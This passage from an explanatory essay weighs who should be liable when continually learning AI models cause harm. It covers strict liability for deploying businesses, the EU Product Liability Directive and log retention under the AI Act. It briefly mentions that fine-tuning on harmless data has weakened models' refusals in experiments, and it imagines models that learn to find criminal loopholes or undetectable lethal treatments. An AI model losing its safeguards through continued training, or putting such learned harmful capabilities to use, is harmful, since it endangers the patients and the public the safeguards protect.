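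Mint's columnist, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, argues that developers should have to build guardrails that survive continual learning, and that any business that deploys the model should then be strictly liable for harm, meaning that it would have to pay however careful it had been. He compares the developer to an electricity company, whose liability stops at the customer's meter even if bad wiring in the house starts a fire. He imagines a law firm whose model becomes excellent at finding loopholes that criminals could use, and a hospital whose model learns which treatments could kill a patient without detection.

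There are good reasons to hold the business strictly liable. It chooses where the model works and often what it learns from, profits from the result, and is well placed to notice trouble first. Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove what went wrong inside the model's weights. A business that had to pay for the harm would have a strong reason to choose a fixed model over a learning one when the fixed one would do.

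But the electricity comparison fails because a householder can hire an electrician to inspect the wiring, while the insurance agent can't inspect a model's weights. Questioning the model beforehand doesn't solve this, since Bakman and colleagues showed that it cannot reveal how a model will respond to training. If customers share updates, one hospital may also pay for what the model learned at another. The developer designed the procedure for sharing those updates, so it is hard to see why its liability should end once it has delivered the model to either hospital.

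The columnist's condition is also hard to meet. Training on harmless data has repeatedly weakened models' refusals in experiments, so a developer that wanted this protection today would have trouble showing that its guardrails last.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive covers injury to people and certain other losses, so it would not cover every case of discrimination in insurance.

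Who should be liable depends largely on who could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost, and that varies with the kind of learning. A developer that trains a model on users' pooled conversations and sends everyone the update controls the filters, the training and the release, so it should bear most of the liability. A business that trains a private adapter on its own files has a stronger claim to the benefits and should accept more of the risk. An ordinary user who corrects a ferry time in good faith should bear no liability. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users responsible when they deliberately train a model to break the law, but notes that they may be hard to catch or unable to pay.

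Whichever rule a court applies, someone has to prove which version caused the harm and how it came to behave that way. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about a serious incident may be lost or overwritten before the company learns of it, which is much more likely when a model updates every five hours. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The hacking chatbot would go through about 875 versions in that time. Many lawsuits begin later than that, and neither Article 19 nor the article on documentation specifically requires providers to keep old checkpoints.
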